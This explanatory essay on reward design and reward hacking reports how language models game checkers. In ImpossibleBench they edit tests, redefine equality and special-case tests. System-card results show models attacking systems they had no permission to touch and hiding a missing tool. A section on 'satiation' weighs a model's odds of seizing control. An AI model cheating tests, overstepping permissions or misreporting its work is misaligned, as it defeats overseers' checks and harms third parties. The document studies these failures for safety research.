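Suppose the robot should collect 4.5 parcels on average. It takes a lift that goes to a storeroom with probability 0.8 and to a cupboard otherwise. It can collect up to 10 parcels in the storeroom and up to 5 in the cupboard. Once it enters the lift, its expected total can range from 0 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The target of 4.5 is halfway along this range, so λ = 0.5. The new target is therefore 5 in the storeroom and 2.5 in the cupboard, which keeps the average at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.5. If no single action can meet a target exactly, the agent chooses at random between one that falls short and one that goes over, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target.

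The rule works in general because Q_min and Q_max are averages over the possible next states. The average of the next reward plus the new target is therefore Q_min + λ(Q_max − Q_min), which equals A.

Subtracting each reward from the target can fail. Suppose the target is 8, and the robot's first action brings in either 12 parcels or 2, with equal probability. If it gets 2, it can collect 6 more, but if it gets 12, it can't give any back. Its average is then (12 + 8)/2 = 10 instead of 8.

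Many policies can meet the same target, and some are terrible. A system with a target for the Earth's average temperature could meet it by tossing a coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designer still needs other criteria to choose among the policies, such as avoiding extreme actions and keeping results close to the average. Having many policies that meet the target gives the designer much more scope to apply these criteria than if only one policy were optimal.

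In early experiments, learning versions looked promising on simple repeated choices among a few options but struggled in more complex tasks. An ordinary learner only has to rank its actions correctly, while the rescaling rule needs accurate figures for the best and worst achievable totals. Simple subtraction gave steadier results in these tests, although it lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the environment and an explicitly programmed decision rule, so it doesn't carry over to a large neural network that learns its behaviour as a whole.

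### Giving a system what it wants

A 2026 proposal called *satiation* is for developers to satisfy the unintended preferences a system already has when those are easy to satisfy. For example, if a language model wants high scores, developers could give it nearly the highest score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work.

Developers would find out how much is enough by offering the model choices between a sure payment and a gamble on something better. Suppose the model values the sure payment as highly as a 99% chance of the best thing it could get. If q is its confidence that the developers will pay, cooperation is worth 0.99q on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Trying to take control is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 0.99q, which is about 94% when q = 0.95 and 49.5% when q = 0.5.

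The calculation resembles the one for the capped robot, but the doubt is about the developers instead of the parcel. It also assumes that the model has no preferences that take a lot of resources to satisfy. If a model has a strong preference for high scores and a weaker one for long-term power, the weaker one may determine its behaviour once the stronger one is satisfied. An overconfident model might attempt a takeover that is likely to fail. The proposal is not meant for systems vastly more powerful than people, since their chance of a successful takeover could exceed any threshold.

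People also disagree about how satiation would affect a model's work. A model that is sure of its score might try less hard, or it might do better on tasks that are hard to check because it would gain nothing from fooling the grader. Extra training could restore its effort but might also make the model harder to satisfy.

There is very little direct evidence so far. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a payment in one conversation and declined to choose in another. That could mean it had no such preferences, couldn't report them, or had learned not to admit to them.

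### Ceilings in language-model training

The best measurements of a ceiling's effects come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model learns to produce responses that score highly on a *reward model*, which is learned from people's comparisons of responses. If training continues for too long, the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. When a user asked for a comparison of prices in the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one trained model praised Caribbean beaches at length and never compared the prices. In the main experiments, several methods began to fail this way once the average score reached about 6.

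The researchers replaced the score r with min(r, c) for different ceilings c, including 5. They measured quality by the *win rate*, the share of responses that another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred to the trained model's responses from before reinforcement learning. Lower ceilings reduced the raw score but improved the win rate. Increasing the penalty for drifting away from the original model from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

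Their own method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR), uses a smooth ceiling. It takes the reward model's score for a new response, subtracts the score for a reference response written by the original model, and converts the difference d to a reward of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. Raising d from 0 to 2 increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016.

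These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of test questions, after one full pass through the training data:

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.4% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | Move with the average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a PAR-like reward | Upper limit only | 53.8% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 70.9% |
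| PAR | 0 and 1 | 75.4% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the average score, so they never restrict the model for long. In a second pass through the data, the win rate also fell with the rescaled score, but not with PAR.

Part of the benefit may come from steadier training. The algorithm uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return, and very large rewards make its predictions harder to learn. With rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Fu and colleagues observed a smaller and more stable prediction error with PAR than with the raw score.

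The table compares models at the end of training, but all the methods did about equally well when judged by each model's best version from any point in training. The ceiling kept the model from getting worse but didn't improve its best version, so someone who could tell when to stop training would have gained little from it.

Results also varied with the model and the training algorithm. With GRPO, a common algorithm, Llama 3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B's win rate showed no lasting decline on the raw score and ended at about 84%, compared with about 81% with PAR.

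A ceiling works here because the reward model's mistakes are concentrated at high scores. Its estimates tracked the win rate up to a preference probability of about 0.8, but less well above that. If all responses above the ceiling earn the same reward, training does little to push the model into the unreliable range.

A ceiling on reward doesn't help against a planner that can interfere with the scoring. Suppose an honest answer earns the maximum of 5 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, while taking control of the scoring program earns 5 for certain. The expected reward is 4.95 for honesty and 5 for interference. If the designer lowers the ceiling to 1, the values become 0.99 and 1, so interference is still worth more. The models in these experiments had no such option, because each episode ended after a single response.

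## What do language models do when the task is impossible?

Developers train language models on large sets of coding and mathematics problems, and a program called a *checker* scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code. Some of these problems have no honest solution, perhaps because a test contains a mistake. The intended goal is then unreachable from the start, as in a dead end, but the model may still be able to earn the reward because the checker registers only whether the tests pass.

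### What training does with an unsolvable task

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this training as a Markov decision process in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is usually 0 until the response ends, when the model receives a single score. The discount factor is usually 1, since every response has a maximum length.

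With these choices, a model gets 0 on an impossible task whether it gives up at once, works until it runs out of space, or correctly explains why the task is impossible. Fooling the checker gets 1, so the optimal policy is to fool it whenever that is possible.

The training algorithm GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation) has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt's *advantage* is

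A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts in a group earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. If one attempt instead earns 1 by exploiting the checker, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is then about 2.65, and each of the other seven attempts gets about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces only the exploit, and if one of the other seven attempts correctly explained the problem, that explanation becomes less likely.

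| Attempts out of eight that exploit the checker | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

These figures are calculated from the method's definition, not measured in a training run. Some programs divide by 7 instead of 8 when calculating the standard deviation, which changes 2.65 to 2.47 and −0.38 to −0.35.

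An honest solution to a hard task also gets 2.65 if it is the only success in its group, so the algorithm treats a breakthrough and a cheat the same way. Even rare exploits matter. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one, about 77 groups in 1,000 will contain at least one exploit. The other 923 add nothing to training, so everything the model learns from those 1,000 impossible tasks favours cheating.

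### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a model's code passes its tests, it is usually hard to tell whether the model cheated, because it may have solved the task honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two public benchmarks and changes their unit tests, the short programs that check whether code gives the right output, so that no honest solution can pass. In its simplest example, the user asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the changed test requires it to report that 7 is not prime.

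Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected answer, so no consistent program can satisfy both. The instructions tell the model to prioritize the written specification over the tests. A program that follows the specification fails, so they count any pass as cheating and use the pass rate as the cheating rate.

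The tasks were 103 self-contained programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. A language model wrote the changes to the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the known correct fix and an empty fix failed, and they removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes under which either fix passed. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

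On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. The study also covered o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks (three of 103).

Models that did better on the original benchmarks generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy problems than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may take longer to find when the software is complicated.

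The cheating took four forms. Models edited the tests despite instructions not to, redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, wrote code that counted how often it had run and changed its answer accordingly, or wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

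### Wording, access and a way out

The researchers then changed the conditions under which the models worked. These are cheating rates on tasks with conflicting tests:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
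| Option to flag a problem | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag a problem | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

All the instructions banned changes to the tests. The loosest also asked the model to pass every test, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On LiveCodeBench, the wording made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues used the strictest wording for their main results, so the 76% already reflects their attempt to discourage cheating.

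Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance. This restriction worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop a model from writing code that recognises a test.

Repeated feedback made cheating slightly more common. When models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average score on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Models given the option to flag a problem could end the run at once by submitting a set phrase. This option lowered scores on the original tasks only a little, but it reduced cheating much less for Opus 4.1 than for the two OpenAI models.

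A pass always violates the specification, but the model may not have meant to cheat. There were few passes when the tests were hidden, and most came from programs written to handle many possible tests. In another case, Opus 4.1 was asked to stop some database software from relying on outdated option names. The changed test expected an outdated name to take priority, and the model wrote code to match, explaining that older programs would otherwise break. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A second model, which they had asked to look for cheating, accepted it.

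### How models of 2026 behave

Developers now report similar tests in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic measured how often three Claude models cheated on its own impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives the rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and All Things How gives the rates for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Tasks | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against cheating |
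|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

By default, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6, but an instruction not to cheat reduced its cheating far more. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more when given the same kind of instruction. Small differences may mean little. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 runs. In that case, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three runs.

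Cybersecurity tests allow more serious shortcuts. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a secret text, the "flag". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses the hardest problems from a capture-the-flag benchmark, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby system that was easier to break into but that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

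OpenAI cautions that this test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, also often included speculation about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Astra may therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result when it gave the same model, Astra, difficult security exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by offering them malicious code under a false identity. OpenAI reports that such behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

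Anthropic built its test after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The test is a simulated exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

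A model can also fail by hiding that it could not do the job. OpenAI gave its models questions that normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

Very few of these percentages can be compared. A pass on ImpossibleBench may mean changing one line in a test file, whereas a failure in the security tests means attacking a computer system. The main ImpossibleBench figures come from runs with strict instructions, so neither column of Anthropic's results is comparable. Even on what appears to be the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol has two reported rates, 55.4% and the 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra.

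Published numbers can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) corrected its results on impossible coding tasks more than three months after releasing the system card for Claude Opus 4, so the first edition still contains the wrong results. Comparisons are safest when one developer ran the models on the same tasks with the same prompt and effort.

### Removing unsolvable tasks from training

If impossible tasks can teach a model only to cheat, it makes sense to remove them. The simplest filter drops every task on which the model never earns a reward, but under GRPO those tasks have no effect on the model anyway. The damage comes from impossible tasks that the model sometimes passes by cheating, and the filter keeps these because their pass rate is above zero.

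The filter also discards hard tasks that the model could learn to solve. If an honest attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 64 attempts will all fail with probability 53%.

A better check is to run a known correct solution and keep the task only if that solution passes. Zhong and colleagues did this for their SWE-bench set and dropped tasks whose original fix failed on their system. The check works only when a correct solution is known, and it doesn't catch tasks that have both an honest solution and an easier exploit.

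The argument for filtering out impossible tasks is based mostly on how the training signal is calculated. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiments don't measure the effect of filtering. Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. It also found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. That finding supports changing the mix of training tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing impossible ones.

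Because developers can't find every exploit, Anthropic has also tried to limit the side effects of cheating. The Decoder describes a model that had learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved in other ways, such as writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic's remedy was an "inoculation prompt", an instruction during training that presents cheating as allowed. The prompt is meant to keep the model from learning to break rules more generally when it cheats, though it doesn't prevent the cheating itself.

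### Rewarding a report that the task cannot be done

Training could instead reward a model for saying that a task is impossible. Suppose such a report earns q whether or not it is true, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A model with probability p of success has an expected reward of p if it tries, so it should try only when p is greater than q. The reward q plays the same role as the penalty for the give-up action in planning. If q is 0.5 and a model has a 0.4 probability of solving each of 100 tasks, it earns 50 by reporting them all as impossible, more than the 40 it would expect from trying them all.

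A low q keeps the model working but doesn't stop it from cheating. If an exploit succeeds with probability x, reporting is better than cheating only when q is greater than x. The designer therefore needs a q above x but below the chance of success on the hardest tasks worth attempting. If exploits work half the time and those tasks have a 30% chance of success, no value of q meets both conditions. Hiding the tests or catching more cheats would lower x and could make a suitable q possible.

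Alternatively, the designer can reward only correct reports, so that a false report on a solvable task gets nothing. This requires training tasks that the designer knows are impossible, which altered tests like those in ImpossibleBench could provide. If q = 1, a model that is sure a task is impossible gets a reward of 1 for saying so, which is better than any exploit that might fail.

A model that isn't sure may still give up too readily. Let u be its probability that the task is impossible, and s its chance of success if the task is solvable. A report is worth qu and an attempt is worth (1 − u)s, so it should report when

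u > s / (q + s)

On a hard task with s = 0.1, a reward of q = 1 favours reporting that the task is impossible once the model assigns that a 9% probability. Lowering q to 0.1 raises the threshold to 50%. Keeping q at 1 and deducting 1 for a false report instead raises it to 52%.

GRPO complicates the choice of q because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If one attempt in eight earns q for a report and the rest earn 0, the report's advantage is 2.65 whether q is 0.01 or 0.99. If false reports earn q too, even a tiny q can train a model to give up on hard but solvable tasks. When each honest attempt has a 5% chance of success, the other seven all fail 70% of the time, and the report then gets the full 2.65 advantage. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.875q, so a small reward would have a small effect.

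The closest evidence comes from giving GPT-5 the option to flag a problem, which cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. This option was an instruction to a finished model, not a reward in training, but the result suggests that GPT-5 could often recognise an impossible task and lacked an acceptable way to respond. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when it trained Astra, and Astra did much better than its predecessor. But OpenAI also changed many other parts of the training, from the initial data to the grading, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

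### Pursuing the score or misreading the user

There are two main explanations of why models cheat on impossible tasks. One is that training has rewarded passing the tests by any means, so the model has learned to pursue that. The other is that the model misreads the user, for example by assuming that someone who supplies tests mainly wants them to pass, or that anything not forbidden is allowed. A clearer statement of what the user wants should stop the cheating if the model is misreading the user, but not if it has learned to pursue passing the tests. In that case, the cheating should also increase with more training that rewards it.

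Some results fit well with the explanation that models misread their instructions. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on LiveCodeBench from 92% to 1%, and clearer limits cut Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation from 12% of runs to 0.4%. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to models being too eager to finish the task and also reading instructions too permissively. It bases this on chains of thought, which may not show the real cause of an action.

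Other results are hard to explain in this way. Models edited tests even when the instructions told them in capital letters not to. In the forum post *System card*, Taucher (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 working on a mathematical proof. The model worked out that the theorem could not be true, then submitted a solution that looked reasonable. It had understood the problem, though it might still have thought the user wanted some kind of answer.

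The most direct evidence that models learn to pursue the score comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested models on coding and other tasks with exploitable flaws. Every frontier model exploited some of the flaws, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least. Reinforcement learning to improve reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploitation. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on texts that discuss reward hacking, without showing how to do it, could also raise or lower how often it cheated.

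Anthropic tried to separate the explanations by rerunning its models from points within the real incidents and editing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was permitted. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as expected if it had misread the situation.

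Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the task history, were much more likely to judge them real. So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly but tended not to when doing so would have meant abandoning the task.

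This suggests that the two explanations can overlap, since a strong inclination to finish may lead a model to misread its situation. It is less clear that reinforcement learning produced the habit, because the examples of such reasoning that Anthropic found in its training records did not become more common during training.

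## How can a designer check an objective before training on it?

Designers usually look for faults in a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. This is slow, and it can miss faults that the agent has not yet learned to exploit. A few lines of arithmetic would reveal many of the faults described so far, but practitioners seldom do this arithmetic. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, while only two had scored example runs.

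### How often experts get it wrong

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to design a reward for a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be fed on as many of them as possible. Eating feeds it for one step, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step.

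Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer is 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of participants added further incentives.

The researchers used value iteration to compute the best policy under each submitted reward, then checked whether it kept the agent fed as often as the best policy under the simple reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so more than half of the experts had failed to encode the task.

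One participant set the reward at 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for meeting just one of the two needs, and −0.05 for meeting neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects a little under 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that travels between water and food averages about 0.65 per step if the journey takes 3 steps. If the journey takes 9 steps, the average drops to about 0.4, because the agent usually gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. An agent maximizing this reward will therefore travel to eat when the journey takes 3 steps, but stay at the water when it takes 9.

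Most participants (83%) had graded the states by how good they seemed. They gave "not thirsty" a higher number than "thirsty" because it is better. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, and Booth and colleagues identify the failure to consider this as the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Trial and error did not reliably lead people to better rewards either. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). A trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward describes the task. These results come from one toy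 problem and one-hour sessions, though a real task is unlikely to be easier to get right.

### Comparing runs by hand

The simplest check is to list a few runs whose ranking from best to worst nobody would dispute, calculate each run's return, and see whether the returns give the same ranking. The list should include doing nothing until time runs out, ending the episode at once, and repeating any loop that yields reward. The calculation should use the same discount factor and treatment of episode endings as training.

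Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this check to published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare two runs. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the run that crashed a higher return.

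For example, a reward from CARLA, a driving simulator, pays 1 for every metre of progress. On a 1 km drive, success returns about 1,003, crashing halfway returns 501 and staying parked returns 0. The crash itself lowers the return by only about 2, nearly all of it for leaving the lane. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

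Comparing runs can also reveal subtler faults. Suppose a designer rewards a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then gets the same average return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. If an agent has already misbehaved, they suggest editing the bad behaviour out of that run, changing as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

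One wrong pair proves that there is a fault but doesn't measure it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparisons into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. If a person and the reward order P pairs of runs the same way and Q pairs in opposite ways, with no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so it runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A fuller version of the formula adjusts for ties. The score also covers policies with uncertain results, which the reward ranks by expected return.

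In the driving example, success returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person who would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% risk of a crash would reverse that ranking. This is the only one of the six pairs on which the person's ranking differs from the reward's, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score gives every pair equal weight, although an error on this one may lead to a fatal crash.

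In one study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and seeing the score made them 41% more likely to pick rewards that produced good policies. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using 15 pairs of video clips that an expert had ranked. All 11 could see the return of each clip, and six also saw the score.

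Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. The groups were tiny, and the standard error in the group without the score was also 20 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. The work was still laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

A perfect score shows only that the objective handles the listed runs correctly. The optimal policy may do something that isn't on the list, so the initial list should include runs in which the agent stalls, quits or loops.

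### At what risk is the agent indifferent?

Two of the nine driving rewards did rank crashing below staying parked. To test them further, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each reward would accept. Let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns, with G for the return of a run:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

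p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

One of the two rewards came from a system for driving through crowds. Its returns were about −516 for a crash, −120 for staying parked and −31 for success, so p is 0.962. At that probability, the car completes about 25 drives per crash. Each drive is 40 metres long, so driving scores better than staying parked under this reward for any car that travels more than 1.02 km per collision. The threshold for the other reward, which was for crossing a junction, was 0.11 km.

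Knox and colleagues compared these distances with accident statistics. Even under the stricter reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that teenager's.

The same equation gives the penalty a designer would need. For the CARLA reward to make driving worthwhile only above 2,000 km per collision, roughly the level of the drunk teenager, a drive that ends in a crash would have to return about −2 million instead of 501, because a successful kilometre returns 1,003.

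A penalty of that size could defeat the training, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and may learn to stay parked instead of improving. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. With either method, the final objective reflects the risk that people will accept.

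### Can the agent reach the goal from every start?

A reward can rank every run correctly and still be useless from a state where success is impossible. For a small model, a designer can find such states by working backwards:

1. Mark the goal.
2. Mark every state in which some action has a chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Repeat until no new states qualify.

Any state left unmarked is a dead end. This requires knowing which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

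A marked state may still have only a small chance of reaching the goal. To find the states from which some policy reaches the goal with certainty, the designer deletes every action that might lead to an unmarked state, clears the marks, and repeats the marking with the remaining actions. The designer continues until a round deletes nothing. In finite problems, the states still marked at the end are exactly those with a proper policy.

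Even when the agent can reach the goal, the reward may make some other behavior optimal. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent could always reach the food, but the invalid rewards made it stay at the water. Booth and colleagues' test checks for this by computing the best policy for each of the 12 placements of food and water. A designer who had checked only adjacent corners would have passed 83% of the rewards. For a problem too large to solve exactly, a designer can run the same test on a scaled-down version, as long as that version keeps the longest journeys and the worst starting positions.

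### Sorting states into tiers

Instead of checking a reward afterwards, a designer can write it in a form that excludes certain mistakes. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort states into obstacles, goals and everything else, which they call the background. All the states in a group have the same reward. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the run, and the rewards must satisfy

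r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the discounted total reward for moving among background states forever. A goal must be worth more than this total, and an obstacle must be worth less.

The condition works because of what a delay does to the return. Reaching a goal at step t + 1 instead of step t changes the return by

γᵗ(1 − γ) · [r_background / (1 − γ) − r_goal]

which is negative. With an obstacle in place of the goal, the same expression is positive. Reaching goals sooner and obstacles later therefore always raises the return.

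It follows that no other policy *dominates* the optimal one. One policy dominates another if, at every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some time step. This guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities.

Putting the three rewards in the right order isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a grid with lava, always with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. In one of their examples, lava gives −1, ordinary squares −0.9 and the goal 0, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever has a discounted total of −9, so stepping into the lava gives a higher return. Changing −0.9 to −0.05 raises the total for wandering to −0.5 and satisfies the condition.

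The guarantee doesn't determine how much risk the agent should take. Suppose the only route to a goal worth 0 has a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle worth −1,000 on the first step, while the background gives −1 per step and γ = 0.9. These rewards satisfy the condition, but the risk alone lowers the expected return by 90, while waiting forever lowers it by only 10, so the agent waits. No policy dominates waiting, because every attempt at the goal risks hitting the obstacle. A designer still has to calculate the indifference point.

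Designers can add tiers for subgoals, with each tier's reward at least 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as that of the tier above. An agent then can't gain by lingering at a subgoal, because moving up a tier is always better. On a grid where the agent collects four flags in order before reaching the goal, a six-tier reward led to faster learning than a penalty of 1 per step or a shaping reward built from the same tiers. But the gaps between rewards grow quickly, since at γ = 0.99 each tier is at least 100 times as negative as the one above. In one task with image inputs, using more than five tiers slowed learning, probably because rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 0 made the top tiers nearly identical.

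### Counting only the highest reward

Looping pays because rewards add up. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, remove the addition. Their agent maximises the expected value of the largest discounted reward in the episode:

max { R₁, γR₂, γ²R₃, … }

On the racecourse with γ = 0.99, circling the target was worth 24.4 and finishing 8.2. Under the new objective, circling is worth 0.96, the value of its first target alone, and finishing is still worth 8.2. Because the objective is discounted, γ must be high enough for the agent to prefer the goal, although Veviurko and colleagues say that the designer only has to give the goal the highest reward. The finish here is 16 steps further away than the first target and has ten times the reward, so finishing is better only if γ is above about 0.87.

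The agent has to remember its best reward so far. Suppose it has just received 6 and can choose between two coin flips, one that gives 12 or 0 and another that gives 9 or 7. The first leaves it with a maximum of 12 or 6, for an average of 9, while the second averages 8. Without the earlier 6, the averages would be 6 and 8, and the second would be better. Earlier methods ignored the best reward so far and could choose wrongly when outcomes were random. Veviurko and colleagues add it to the state, adjusted for discounting, and prove that a version of the Bellman equation then holds.

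One test of the idea used mazes where a ball earned rewards on every cell along the route to the goal, or on every second, third or fourth cell. As the rewarded cells got further apart, two standard learning algorithms tended to settle on a single rewarded cell. The same algorithms with the new objective reached the goal at every spacing. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target. The standard algorithm failed, but the modified one learned the task.

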